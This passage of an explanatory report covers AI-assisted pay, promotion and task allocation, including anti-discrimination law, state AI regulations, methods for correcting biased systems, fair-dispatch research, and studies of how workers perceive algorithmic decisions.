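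Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected trait. An employer that told its software to offer women lower pay would be liable even if the average difference were tiny. The rule also covers shift schedules. In 2023 a federal appeals court allowed a claim by female jail officers in Dallas whose employer let only men take full weekends off. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that an employee transferred because of her sex needs to show only "some harm" to the terms of her job, not significant harm. Intent is harder to prove when a model has learned a bias that nobody asked for. If a matched-pair audit revealed the bias and the employer kept using the model, a worker would have a stronger argument that the employer had chosen the result.

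Disparate impact does not require intent. The Supreme Court recognized it in 1971, in the Duke Power case about the diploma requirement, and Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991. The claim has three steps:

1. The worker identifies an employment practice and shows that it causes a disparity.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
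3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that a less harmful alternative would serve the employer's purpose and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

Fair overall results do not excuse an unfair step in a selection process. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 26 of 48 Black candidates for promotion passed a written test (54%), compared with 206 of 259 white candidates (80%), a pass-rate ratio of 0.68. The state then promoted 23% of the Black candidates and 13.5% of the white ones. The Supreme Court ruled that the Black candidates who had failed the test could still sue, because the law protects individuals, not just the group's overall result.

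The reverse problem is harder for workers. In the earlier example, a four-stage process with a ratio of 0.9 at every stage had an overall ratio of 0.66. No single practice caused most of that gap, yet a worker must normally name the particular practice that caused it, unless the parts of the process can't be separated for analysis.

The Equal Pay Act of 1963 is narrower and in some ways stricter. It compares a worker's pay with that of someone of the other sex in the same establishment whose job requires equal skill, effort and responsibility under similar conditions. The worker does not have to prove intent or present a regression analysis, and in principle a pay difference of any size can count. The employer has to prove that the difference comes from seniority, merit, the quantity or quality of production, or another factor other than sex.

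Under that last defense, an employer might argue that its algorithm is a factor other than sex, but the question would then be what information the algorithm used. US appeals courts disagree about whether an employer can rely on a worker's previous salary, which the EU directive forbids employers to ask about. The Act also does not cover different jobs of equal value, so EIGE's sous chefs and event coordinators could compare their pay under EU law but not under the Act.

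### The legal standing of the four-fifths rule

The four-fifths rule comes from the federal agencies' 1978 guidelines, not from Title VII, and courts can consider those guidelines but do not have to follow them. Courts often rely on statistical significance instead. The Supreme Court suggested in 1977 that a difference of more than two or three standard deviations would be suspicious.

The two approaches lead to different conclusions about both companies from the earlier test for chance results. The large company passes the four-fifths rule but could still face a strong claim, while a worker at the small company, which fails the rule, would struggle to win with those figures alone.

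The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has moved to withdraw the guidelines. Withdrawal would remove the agencies' rule of thumb but not disparate-impact liability, which only Congress or the courts can end. Employers could still treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning, and New York City's audits would still include impact ratios.

### The federal retreat

On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability. That September, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission told its staff to close, by the end of the month, pending complaints that rested only on disparate impact.

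The order did not repeal Title VII, and the federal government continues to enforce the law's ban on disparate treatment. Workers can still sue once the commission has issued a notice of their right to do so, and states can enforce their own laws. But a worker without the commission's help has to pay for the investigation or find a lawyer who will, and the evidence is usually in the employer's or vendor's records. The drop in federal enforcement therefore matters most for AI, since a rejected employee may not know that software ranked the candidates.

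### The argument over disparate impact

Supporters argue from the purpose of the law. In the Duke Power case, Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that Title VII prohibits practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". Otherwise, an employer that had long kept Black workers out of good jobs could continue to do so with a diploma rule that never mentioned race. In a 2015 housing case, Justice Anthony Kennedy added that this kind of liability helps counter "unconscious prejudices and disguised animus" that are hard to prove as intentional discrimination.

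Both arguments apply to software. If workers always had to prove intent, an employer could buy a model that underrated women, avoid asking how it worked, and face little risk of liability.

Opponents say that unequal results are a poor sign of discrimination, and that the law pushes employers toward the discrimination it is supposed to prevent. The 2025 order describes the doctrine as a "near insurmountable presumption of unlawful discrimination" wherever outcomes differ. In the same housing case, Justice Clarence Thomas objected to treating an institution with a neutral practice as "guilty of discrimination until proved innocent". Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in 2009 that the doctrine places "a racial thumb on the scales", because employers must look at the racial results of their policies and act on them.

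Scalia was writing about *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a dispute over promotions in the New Haven fire department. The pass rate on the captains' exam was 64% for white candidates and 37.5% for both Black and Hispanic candidates, a ratio of 0.59. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit, and firefighters who had done well sued. The Supreme Court held that discarding the results because of race was disparate treatment, since the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact suit.

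The order's description seems exaggerated, because an employer can defend a practice that is job-related. Scalia's objection is more serious, because an employer that monitors impact ratios is paying attention to race, and *Ricci* shows that it can be sued for reacting in the wrong way.

A partial answer is to look for a better selection method before anyone's promotion depends on it. If two models predict job performance equally well and one produces a smaller gap between groups, an employer that chooses that model still applies the same rule to every candidate. Title VII separately forbids adjusting test scores or using different cutoffs by race or sex. Critics may argue that choosing a model for its racial results is still a decision based on race, and the Supreme Court has not settled that question for AI.

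### State and city laws

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that substantially helps decide whom to hire or promote. It does not cover pay. An employer may not use such software unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The employer must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using it.

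The auditor must calculate impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by the two combined, but no ratio makes the tool unlawful under this rule. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although the published figure might help someone bring a discrimination claim. Enforcement has been weak. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

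Since January 1, 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating in decisions including promotion, selection for training, discipline and the terms of employment. Employers may not use zip codes as a stand-in for protected groups and must tell workers when they use AI for these decisions. The law doesn't require an audit or set a numerical limit, so employers decide how to test for discriminatory effects.

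California's employment regulations on automated systems, in force since October 2025, apply existing discrimination law to promotion and other decisions. They treat an employer's bias testing, or lack of it, as relevant evidence in a lawsuit.

Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that would have required employers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and to assess high-risk systems every year. The legislature postponed its start from February 1 to June 30, 2026. In May 2026 the state appears to have replaced it with a narrower law, due to start on January 1, 2027, that focuses on notice, explanation, correction of data and human review. Employers there should check the final text, but the law is moving from preventing unfair outcomes toward explaining decisions.

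Some lawmakers want to restrict the data that employers use to set pay. A 2025 Colorado bill, HB25-1264, would have prohibited using surveillance data about individuals to set their wages by algorithm, but it did not pass. Such a ban would address personalized pay but would not require measuring anyone's earnings, so a platform could obey it and still send all the best trips to the same drivers.

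### The requirements side by side

| Law | Decisions covered | Test | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Pay Transparency Directive, where transposed | Pay | Gap between women's and men's average pay in each category of workers | 5%, if neither justified nor corrected within six months |
| EU AI Act, from December 2, 2027 | Promotion, terms of work, behavior-based task allocation, performance evaluation | Providers check for bias; employers have notice and oversight duties | None |
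| EU Platform Work Directive, where transposed | Automated decisions about platform work | Evaluation of effects on working conditions and equal treatment, at least every two years | None |
| Title VII, disparate treatment | Pay, promotion and other terms | Whether the employer treated someone worse because of a protected trait | Some harm |
| Title VII, disparate impact | Pay, promotion and other terms | Whether a practice causes a disparity that the employer cannot justify | No fixed figure; 0.8 and statistical significance serve as guides |
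| Equal Pay Act | Pay for equal work | Comparison with a worker of the other sex | Any difference without an accepted reason |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Promotion and hiring | Yearly independent audit of impact ratios | None; the employer must publish the results |
| Illinois Human Rights Act | Promotion, training, discipline and other terms | Whether the use of AI has a discriminatory effect | No fixed figure |
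| Colorado's replacement law, from January 1, 2027 | Significant employment decisions | None on outcomes; notice, explanation and human review | None |

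## Correcting an unfair allocation

An employer that finds an unfair pay gap has to give back pay to the people it underpaid, since repairing the system only changes future decisions. It also has to repair the system so that it doesn't underpay them again. It can do this by changing the data, the model or the review of the model's recommendations.

### Correcting the data

Errors caused by leave are the easiest to correct. The company removes the months of leave from the calculation and compares sales per month worked, as in the case of Bob and Sue. The resulting average is noisier because it covers fewer months. If a manager's monthly sales typically vary by $30,000, a twelve-month average has a standard error of about $8,700 and a six-month average about $12,200, so one lucky month affects the shorter average more.

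Removing months of leave from a sales total is not enough if the leave has already affected other records, such as performance reviews. The California Civil Rights Department's *Civil Rights Department Reaches $14.4 Million Settlement with Microsoft* (2024) describes such a case. The department alleged that employees who took protected leave got lower bonuses and worse reviews, and that the reviews then hurt their chances of raises, stock awards and promotion. Microsoft told Quartz that the allegations were inaccurate, but it agreed to pay $14.2 million to workers and to hire an independent consultant to help ensure that managers ignore protected leave when deciding rewards and promotions.

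Biased ratings are harder to correct because nobody knows what the accurate rating would have been. The company needs better evidence, such as blind-marked samples of work. If two assessors each spend an hour on every employee, assessing 1,000 employees takes 2,000 hours, so it makes sense to start with a random sample of 100 employees to estimate how large the bias is.

### Why a company can't just add points

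*Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964* forbids employers to adjust scores based on sex on employment-related tests used in hiring or promotion. If a promotion test underrates women by five points on average, the employer may not correct it by adding five points to every woman's score. The statute has no exception for a test that the employer believes is biased.

It is less clear whether a manager's rating or an AI score for potential counts as such a test. But changing either one because of a person's sex would still expose the employer to a disparate treatment claim. The repair that follows from the earlier counterfactual fairness example, subtracting half a point from men's ratings before calculating raises, would carry the same risk.

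Adding five points to every woman's score is also inaccurate. A woman the test scored correctly would end up five points too high, and one it underrated by twelve would still be seven too low. Removing the questions that cause the bias and rescoring everyone is legally safer and should bring more people close to the right score.

### Changing the model

A company can drop a factor from the model or give it less weight. If a degree adds five times as much to salaries as to the value of a person's work, as in the earlier example, the company can cut the degree's weight to a fifth. Dropping the degree from the model would ignore the value it does add to the work.

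Dropping a factor can also fail because a retrained model may shift its weight to a similar factor, such as university name. It can also discard useful information, as dropping potential ratings did in Benson and colleagues' simulation. No field study appears to have measured how pay gaps change when an employer drops a factor from a working pay system.

Another option is to leave the factors alone and add a fairness constraint, so that the software picks the best result that keeps inequality below a limit. A penalty also discourages inequality, but allows more of it if the gain in output is large enough.

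### How an algorithm trades output against equality

A simple allocation algorithm with a penalty gives each possible plan a score:

score = total output − *w* × inequality.

The weight *w* is how much output the company would give up to reduce inequality by one unit.

Suppose four passengers request trips. Driver A is near all of them, so each trip is worth $20 to A after the cost of reaching the passenger. Driver B is farther away, so the same trips are worth $16, $10, $6 and $2 to B. Output is what the two drivers earn together, and inequality is the gap between their earnings. The algorithm scores all 16 ways to share the trips and picks the plan with the highest score. Each of these four plans is the best at one of the weights shown.

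| Trips given to B | A earns | B earns | Total | Gap | Score, *w* = 0 | Score, *w* = 0.2 | Score, *w* = 1 | Score, *w* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $80 | $0 | $80 | $80 | **80** | 64 | 0 | −320 |
| Trip 1 | $60 | $16 | $76 | $44 | 76 | **67.2** | 32 | −144 |
| Trips 1 and 2 | $40 | $26 | $66 | $14 | 66 | 63.2 | **52** | −4 |
| Trips 2, 3 and 4 | $20 | $18 | $38 | $2 | 38 | 37.6 | 36 | **28** |

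Giving trip 1 to B reduces output by $4 and narrows the gap by $36, so each dollar of narrowing costs about 11 cents. A company with a weight of 0.2 would accept a cost of up to 20 cents per dollar, so it makes the change. Giving B trip 2 as well costs 33 cents per dollar, which is too much at a weight of 0.2 but acceptable at a weight of 1.

At a weight of 5, both drivers earn less than they would at a weight of 1. The algorithm gives B the three least valuable trips because B's earnings then almost match A's. This is leveling down, and it happens because the penalty depends only on the gap between their earnings. If the company instead ranked the plans by the lower of the two earnings, it would choose trips 1 and 2 for B, who would get $26.

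### What fair dispatch algorithms achieve in simulation

A real platform can't list every plan, since even ten trips can be assigned to ten drivers in ten billion ways. Kumar and Yeoh's incentives-based framework scores each possible assignment separately. It starts with an existing model that estimates how much a trip is worth to each driver in the long run. It then estimates how much fairness would improve if a particular driver got the trip, compares that with the average improvement if another available driver got it, and lowers the score for drivers who are already ahead. A central program picks the combination of assignments with the highest total score.

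The objective is (1 − β) × output + β × fairness, where β runs from 0 to 1. If fairness is measured as negative inequality, a β of 0.5 is equivalent to a weight of 1 in the table. The company can change β without retraining the model.

One of their tests shows that equalizing shares too often reduces total output. Four workers share one job for 100 steps, and each handover uses up a step in which nobody earns anything. Total output is 100 if one worker keeps the job and 50 if the workers hand it over constantly. The best fair plan gives each worker one long turn, for 24 units each and 96 in total. With suitable settings, the framework came close to this plan. An employer that shares good shifts equally over a month may therefore lose much less output than one that insists on equal shares every day.

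Kumar and Yeoh also simulated 1,000 vehicles in Manhattan, using real requests from a busy morning. As the fairness weight rose, their method kept reducing the differences between drivers. A variant of an older method eventually made those differences larger than they were with no fairness adjustment. However, Kumar and Yeoh measured drivers' income by the number of trips, so a driver with ten airport runs would count as earning the same as one with ten short trips.

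In another simulation, *RideSkill* (2026) found that raising the fairness weight reduced differences between vehicles without much loss of performance. The weight helped less when the software already sent idle cars to busy areas, because idle cars tended to be the low earners. For a platform, moving idle drivers to busy areas may be a cheaper first step than penalizing inequality.

*LLM-ODDR* (Lyu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested a language model on Manhattan data, using it to dispatch taxis and reposition idle ones while balancing the platform's revenue against fairness in drivers' income. The paper reports that the model outperformed traditional methods but needed more computation. *HCRide* (2025) reports gains of 2% in efficiency and about 5% in fairness, but it defines fairness in terms of passengers' waiting times. A platform that buys "fair dispatch" software should check whether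 the fairness applies to drivers or passengers.

Hosseini and Schierreich prove that, for delivery orders, finding a plan that meets the minimax share, where no courier's workload is heavier than necessary, is computationally hard in general, even with two couriers. It becomes manageable when there are few orders, or when the road network has few junctions or dead ends. Removing wasted journeys is much easier. A fast algorithm can do this for any existing plan without making any courier's route longer, so a company could apply it to the plans it already uses.

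None of these results comes from a deployment. Real drivers can turn down trips, log off or switch to a rival app, and any of these choices could change both the output and the shares.

### What happened when Lyft guaranteed drivers a share

Lyft tried a different remedy on real drivers. In February 2024 it guaranteed that drivers in its major markets would earn at least 70% of what their passengers paid each week after taxes and other outside fees were deducted. If a driver's passengers paid $1,000 after those fees and the driver had earned $650, Lyft would add $50. It also began to show drivers what the passenger paid for each ride and how much Lyft kept. Three months later it extended both changes nationwide.

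Li, Liu and Sundararajan (2026), in *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies*, used the staggered start as a natural experiment, with data from Lyft on about 47 million rides in Los Angeles and two neighboring markets. The changes raised drivers' weekly hours by 8.6% to 33.3%, depending on the comparison. The effect shrank over time but stayed positive.

The lower estimate seems safer. Drivers entered the program by completing a trip in Los Angeles, so some comparisons may partly reflect who was already out driving. The 8.6% comes from comparing drivers with themselves a year earlier. The study counts "hours" from accepting a trip to dropping off the passenger, so it can't show whether drivers waited longer between trips.

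The reported 18% to 81% rise in hourly earnings needs similar caution. The averages appear to count weeks without driving as zero, so they would rise if drivers simply worked in more weeks. Lyft's revenue per hour from these drivers also rose, by 10.5% to 63.2%.

The guarantee doesn't fully explain the response. Drivers who had received more than 70% in every week before the change still increased their hours by 30.7%, compared with 41.7% for the rest. Li and colleagues infer that seeing the breakdown of each fare had a separate effect. The security of a guaranteed minimum may also have appealed to drivers who had never needed it.

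Drivers also changed where they worked. The share of their trips that began in busy areas rose by 17%. The Gini coefficient of driver supply, which here measures inequality between areas rather than between drivers' earnings, rose slightly, though Li and colleagues call this result preliminary. If it is correct, a change that gave drivers a better deal from Lyft also left quiet neighborhoods with a smaller share of the cars.

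The guarantee covers the split between Lyft and each driver, not the split among drivers. Two drivers whose passengers paid $1,000 and $500 are guaranteed $700 and $350, so one still gets twice as much as the other. To share good trips more evenly, a platform also has to change how it assigns them.

### Reviewing decisions before they take effect

A company can leave the software as it is and have someone check the cases that look wrong, such as a recommended raise far below what the accepted factors predict. This catches individual errors that no change to the model would fix. The checking takes staff time, some of it spent on false alarms.

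The best evidence for review comes from a company that didn't use AI. *Accounting for the Gap*, a study by Emilio Castilla of MIT, compares pay decisions for almost 9,000 employees of a large private company before and after it made managers more accountable for those decisions and the process more transparent. Pay gaps by race, gender and nationality almost disappeared, according to MIT News. The study covers only one company, which introduced accountability and transparency together, so the result doesn't show how much review would achieve alone.

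Review fails when the check that flags cases relies on the same error as the recommendation, such as a job level that is too low. Reviewing only women's cases is also a mistake, because it treats people differently by sex and men with the same problem stay underpaid.

Sometimes a change that applies to everyone works better than reviewing individual cases. Quartz describes a company where bonuses went to whoever asked for them, and women asked far less often. When the company paid every earned bonus automatically, the gap between men and women disappeared. At Google, junior female engineers moved up more slowly because men nominated themselves for promotion more often. That gap disappeared after a senior leader encouraged all engineers to nominate themselves when ready. Neither remedy required anyone to decide who deserved special treatment, though both accounts are brief and lack published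 data.

### Raising pay without gaming the test

When a company raises salaries to close a pay gap, the cheapest way to improve the statistic may help very few people. Suppose one job has nine men and one woman, another has one man and nine women, and women earn $3,000 less than men in both. Raising all ten women to the men's pay would cost $30,000 a year. But a regression that adjusts for job gives these two jobs equal weight, so the company could bring the adjusted gap to zero by giving a $6,000 raise to only the woman in the mostly male job. She would then earn $3,000 more than the men in her job, which would offset the $3,000 gap in the other job, where the nine women would get no raise.

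Anderson, Bjarnadóttir and colleagues used a formal model and an employer's pay data to analyze how a company can shrink its measured gender pay gap at the lowest cost, in *On a Firm's Optimal Response to Pressure for Gender Pay Equity*. They found that the cheapest raises go mainly to people in low-paying jobs whose characteristics resemble the men's. Some men may get raises, and raises for certain women would widen the measured gap. A company can shrink the gap by a much larger percentage than it increases women's pay.

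Some of the same researchers now promote an alternative that sets raises partly by the company's personnel goals. The University of Florida (2023) reports that most of the dozens of firms the researchers worked with closed their pay gaps immediately or within a few years. It also notes that least-cost raises don't identify the cause of the inequality, so the gap can return. A simple safeguard is to calculate each person's shortfall from the company's written standard and pay that amount, regardless of how it changes the regression result.

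Cutting the pay of better-paid colleagues would also close the gap, but the *Equal Pay Act* (Department of Labor text) forbids US employers to reduce any employee's wage rate in order to comply. Such a cut is also morally objectionable, because the colleagues did nothing wrong and the underpaid women would gain nothing.

Employers can reach a similar result by holding back raises for the better-paid group. In *Do Firms Respond to Gender Pay Gap Transparency?*, Bennedsen, Simintzi and colleagues studied a 2006 Danish law that required firms to provide pay statistics by gender. The gap shrank by about two percentage points, or 13%, mainly because men's wages grew more slowly. This is cheaper than raising women's pay, but women wait longer for equal pay. If men earn $60,000 and women $57,000, and their annual raises are 1.2% and 3.2%, the gap takes three years to close. Setting those raises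 by sex would be disparate treatment, so the company would have to base them on how far each person's pay is above or below what is fair.

### Back pay and a second chance at promotion

Raising an underpaid worker's salary doesn't repay what she has already lost. A woman underpaid by $3,000 a year for five years has lost $15,000. Under Title VII, liability for back pay can go back no more than two years before she files a charge, so if she files at the end of those five years, she can recover at most $6,000 of that loss as back pay. The EU's pay directive, in the Council of the EU's text, aims to put the worker where she would have been without the discrimination, including full back pay, related bonuses and interest. Countries must give her at least three years to claim, starting no earlier than when she knows of the violation or could reasonably be expected to know. In both the US and the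 EU, an employer can voluntarily repay the whole $15,000.

Missed promotions are harder to repair because a statistical test doesn't identify who should have been promoted. In the earlier example, women in ten teams received three promotions when eight were expected, and 37 women were not promoted. Under Title VII, a court can't order a promotion for someone the employer passed over for a reason other than discrimination. The company can use corrected ratings to reconsider everyone it passed over, including men.

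If the employer has no vacancies, it can divide the estimated loss among the 37 women. If a promotion is worth $12,000 a year, five missing promotions come to $60,000 a year, or about $1,620 for each woman. This is a poor substitute for reconsideration because it overcompensates the women who would never have been promoted and gives far too little to the five who would have been.

### Does correction sacrifice merit?

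The objection to correction is that it takes rewards away from the people who contribute most, and that everyone loses if output falls. In the trip example, a weight of 1 reduced total earnings from $80 to $66. *The Gender Pay Gap* (Morchio and Moser, 2025) provides evidence from a whole economy, using a model estimated on Brazilian employment records. The model predicts that equal-treatment policies would partly close gender gaps without improving output or welfare. About half the pay gap in the model reflects differences in what jobs offer besides pay, so equalizing pay alone could make some jobs better paid but less attractive in other ways.

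Evidence from inside firms is more favorable to correction. Raising top-performing women's potential ratings improved expected performance in Benson and colleagues' simulation, and stronger performers still got larger raises in Alfitian and colleagues' salary experiment.

These findings are compatible, because whether a correction lowers performance depends on whether the company measured merit accurately. Suppose managers add half a point to men's ratings. A man rated 3.8 deserves 3.3, so a woman rated 3.5 is the better candidate. Promoting her corrects a mistake and should raise output. If both ratings are accurate, promoting her gives up some performance, and the company needs another reason from its written standard, such as need or equality. An employer that doesn't know whether its ratings are accurate should test them before it argues about merit.

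### Retesting after the change

The company should rerun the original test on both the AI's recommendations and the final decisions. It should also count how many people remain below the standard and by how much. In the earlier example, that count would show that the $6,000 raise left nine women underpaid even though it brought the adjusted gap to zero.

A gap can move to a part of the system that nobody corrected. Managers who can no longer change salaries may use bonuses instead, and software that shares trips equally may still send one driver all the short ones. The retest should cover total pay, promotions and the allocation of work, even if the original problem was in only one of them.

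Promotion ratios can also improve after a remedy without the remedy having caused it. Suppose a company picks the five departments with the worst promotion ratios out of fifty and retrains their managers. Some were among the worst five partly by chance, so their ratios would probably have improved the next year anyway. Introducing the remedy in a random half of the departments first gives a fair comparison, but the company shouldn't delay back pay or a known salary correction for the sake of the experiment.

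One retest is not enough, since the effects of Lyft's change were strongest in the first weeks after it. The EU directive requires each joint pay assessment to evaluate whether the measures from earlier assessments worked. Before making a correction, a company not covered by the directive could likewise set the date of the next test and the result that would count as failure.

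## When fair outcomes and fair process come apart

A fair procedure can produce an unfair distribution. Suppose a company has ten equally good salespeople and five rich territories, each worth an extra $8,000 a year in commission. It assigns the territories by a public draw, and the winners keep them for four years. The draw is fair, but over that time five people each earn $32,000 more than their colleagues for the same work. The designer should check the resulting earnings as well as the draw. Swapping territories every year would fix the problem here, because everyone would get two years out of four in a rich territory.

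An unfair process can also produce fair shares. Suppose the company's written standard divides the earlier $30,000 bonus pool into $10,000, $10,000, $4,000 and $6,000. A manager who has never read the standard sets the bonuses from memory, gives no reasons, refuses to hear objections, and happens to choose the same amounts. The shares are fair this year, but nothing in the procedure would have caught a mistake, and next year's shares may be wrong. A designer who sees good results from such a process still has to add records, reasons and a way to object.

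### Leventhal's six criteria

In 1980, Gerald Leventhal proposed the six marks of a fair procedure mentioned at the start. Software can meet some more easily than others.

| Criterion | What it requires | What design can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The same rules for everyone, over time | A fixed formula meets this. A language model, whose answers vary, may not. |
| Bias suppression | No self-interest or prejudice in the decision | Software has no friends to favor, but it can learn prejudice from past ratings. |
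| Accuracy | Correct and sufficient information | The system can flag missing data and show employees their records, but it can't tell whether a rating is right. |
| Correctability | A way to change wrong decisions | The employer can build in appeals, if someone has the power to reverse a decision. |
| Representativeness | Attention to the concerns of those affected | The employer has to ask them. |
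| Ethicality | Respect for basic moral values | The employer has to decide, for example, whether to use private messages as data. |

Consistency is the only criterion that a formula can meet by itself, and it can conflict with accuracy. For example, ranking everyone by annual sales was consistent but underrated Sue after her leave. This is one reason a fair process also needs correctability. *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness* (Lee, Jain and colleagues, 2019) quotes Leventhal's warning that "even the most well-intentioned and competent decision-makers commit errors or oversights".

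### Colquitt's scales

Employers often measure fairness by surveying staff. The management researcher Jason Colquitt published the best-known questionnaire in 2001. It has separate scales for different kinds of fairness, with answers from 1 to 5. On the distributive scale, staff answer four questions about whether an outcome such as pay reflects their effort and contribution, suits their work, and is justified by their performance. On the procedural scale, they answer seven questions about whether they could express a view, influence the result and appeal, and whether the procedure was consistent, unbiased, accurate and ethical.

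Separate scores for procedure and distribution help an employer locate a problem. If employees give average scores of 4.5 for procedure and 2.0 for distribution, a better appeals form is unlikely to help, and the employer should examine the pay itself. But all four distributive questions assume the equity rule, so a company that shares bonuses equally or by need could score badly even if it followed its own standard perfectly.

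The scales also can't detect unfairness that employees don't know about. If men earn $60,000 and women $57,000 for the same work, and salaries are secret, both groups may say their pay reflects their effort. In experiments, people's fairness ratings also depend on who seems to be deciding and on whether the outcome favored them.

### Human and algorithmic managers

Lee (2018), in *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions*, asked 228 online workers to read about one of four decisions and rate its fairness from 1 to 7. The two versions of each description differed only in whether a manager or an algorithm made the decision.

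| Decision | Made by a manager | Made by an algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning maintenance work in a factory | 6.21 | 5.90 |
| Calling in a café worker at short notice | 3.96 | 3.61 |
| Selecting job applicants for interview | 5.78 | 4.20 |
| Evaluating call-center staff | 6.11 | 3.39 |

Only the last two differences were statistically significant. Lee had expected the opposite result for hiring and evaluation, because an algorithm has no favorites. But many participants thought that an algorithm lacked the intuition to judge people and would miss what it couldn't measure. Participants rated the café decision poorly even when a manager made it, because they objected to the short notice. Giving earlier notice might therefore do more to make scheduling fair than changing who draws up the rota.

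Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020), in *When eliminating bias isn't fair*, suggest that people see algorithmic decisions as less fair because they believe an algorithm turns their qualities into numbers and judges those numbers out of context. They call this reductionism. In their first experiment, 199 people read about a company that promoted or laid off half its workforce. Participants rated the decision 4.21 out of 7 for fairness if an algorithm had made it and 4.92 if managers had. They also thought the algorithm considered more factors (about 7.5, compared with 6 for the managers) but gave less attention to qualities such as leadership.

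The largest experiment involved 1,654 employees of a private university, who read about a possible new system for deciding raises, promotions and layoffs. They rated an algorithm 3.35 and a human resources team 3.52, a small but statistically significant difference. What the system measured had a slightly larger effect. A system that emphasized qualities such as leadership scored 3.58, and one that emphasized numbers such as hours worked scored 3.30. An employer worried about the reaction to pay software could therefore start with what the software measures.

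Another of their experiments, on bonuses, is the closest to how companies use pay software today. The 189 participants rated two processes led by an algorithm as less fair than two led by a human resources team. In one of the algorithm-led processes, the team could adjust each bonus by up to 10%. In one of the human-led processes, the team could consult an algorithm after reaching its own view. Many pay systems make a recommendation first and then let a manager change it, which is the order participants rated as less fair.

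People rated reviews by an algorithm lower even when they had more detail about the process. In a fourth experiment, 197 students read exactly what a performance review would consider, including a video in which employees explained their year. They rated the review 3.87 if an algorithm conducted it and 4.35 if a manager did.

These experiments show why staff might reject a less biased system, but didn't test that directly. The descriptions of layoffs and bonuses didn't mention bias, so participants had no evidence that the algorithm had reduced it. The fairness score also averaged answers about the process with one about the outcome, so it can't show whether people objected to the process or the outcome.

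### Explanation and control

Lee and colleagues tested a small but real division. In 23 groups, 71 people used the website Spliddit to divide snacks, which they kept. Each person first stated how much they wanted each item, and an algorithm proposed a division. The researchers then explained the algorithm's rules and showed everyone's preferences and shares in a table. Finally, people could try other divisions themselves, and each group could agree on a new one.

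| Average fairness rating, out of 7 | Own share | Whole group's shares |
|---|---|---|
| After the algorithm's proposal | 5.38 | 4.79 |
| After the explanation | 5.19 | 5.04 |
| After the chance to change it | 6.00 | 5.92 |

The last two rows are calculated from the ratings Lee and colleagues report for people who started out more satisfied and people who started out less satisfied. Explanation had little overall effect because it changed people's minds in both directions. Some learned that a colleague had wanted the item they thought was a poor consolation prize. Others learned that, by their own valuation, they had received much less than everyone else.

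Control raised both ratings, although only 22% of the groups changed the division. Many people tried to improve it and found they couldn't without making someone worse off. The discussion may have helped too, since some people said the result felt fairer after hearing the reasons for others' choices. The study can't separate the two effects, because every group got control and discussion together, always as the last step.

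Two side effects matter for an employer that plans to explain its software. Some participants blamed themselves for a bad result once they saw how their preferences had led to it. Such self-blame is reasonable when dividing snacks, but a worker who declares limited availability because of child care hasn't chosen to be poor. The displayed scores also discouraged sensible trades. In one group, two people agreed to swap an item but changed their minds when a third pointed out that the swap would lower the giver's score.

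### The warehouse experiment

The strongest evidence that perceptions of fairness can change while the distribution of work stays the same comes from a warehouse of the Chinese retailer Alibaba. In *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity*, Bai, Dai and colleagues (2022) studied workers who collect goods from the shelves. Half received their lists of items from a machine that appeared to use an algorithm. The other half got theirs from a person who secretly followed the same algorithm, according to Washington University's Olin Blog. The researchers collected data on 4,486 lists.

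Delve's *The trust-building power of task-assignment algorithms* reports that workers thought a machine assigned tasks more fairly than a person did, and that they were 15.56% to 17.86% more efficient with the machine. Bai attributes the gain to perceived fairness, but some of it might come from not having to deal with a person, since only one group had to.

This result fits Lee's, because assigning warehouse tasks needs little judgment of people. It also shows why a survey can't replace an outcome test. The same algorithm made both sets of assignments, so the survey responses reflected who appeared to have made them. If that algorithm had given women the heavier loads, respondents might still have rated the machine higher.

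### People prefer the algorithm that favors them

In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, 579 workers randomly passed or failed an algorithm's evaluation and rated its fairness. Failing lowered the rating by 1.03 points out of 7, while unequal error rates, such as 10.7% for women and 2.6% for men, lowered it by only 0.40. Failing lowered the rating even among workers who had expected to fail.

Suppose an employer promotes 20% of its men and 10% of its women, then asks everyone to rate how fair the process was. The impact ratio is 0.5, far below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. But 80% of the men and 90% of the women missed out, so if missing out on promotion lowers a person's rating by about one point, women's average rating will be only about 0.1 points lower than men's. Few employers would notice a difference that small.

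Wang and colleagues also varied how the organization had built and used the algorithm. Publishing details about the algorithm or having staff review each decision did not significantly change ratings overall, but publishing details made people react more strongly to unequal error rates. Employers therefore have a reason to fix a biased system before advertising its openness.

### What studies from 2025 and 2026 add

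Most of these experiments predate the everyday use of chatbots at work, and newer research doesn't show a general preference for either humans or algorithms. Lee's and Newman's results agree with the earlier review of AI performance evaluation, which found that greater consistency didn't guarantee approval. No one seems to have repeated Lee's and Newman's comparisons among employees whose raises or promotions an AI actually decided.

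*Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) reports that workers accept lower pay from an AI manager and stay motivated. If this holds, an employer could underpay them without seeing the usual warning signs, such as reduced effort, and anyone who relies on complaints to find unfair pay could miss it.

A field experiment in Peru limits what employers can conclude from the warehouse findings. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, studied 95 legal analysts who handled 1,405 cases for the country's environmental enforcement agency. The agency randomly assigned analysts to receive their cases either from managers, as before, or from an algorithm that spread the workload more evenly. The algorithm reduced the share of cases finished on time by about 5 percentage points, from about 40%, and did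 not change fines or appeals.

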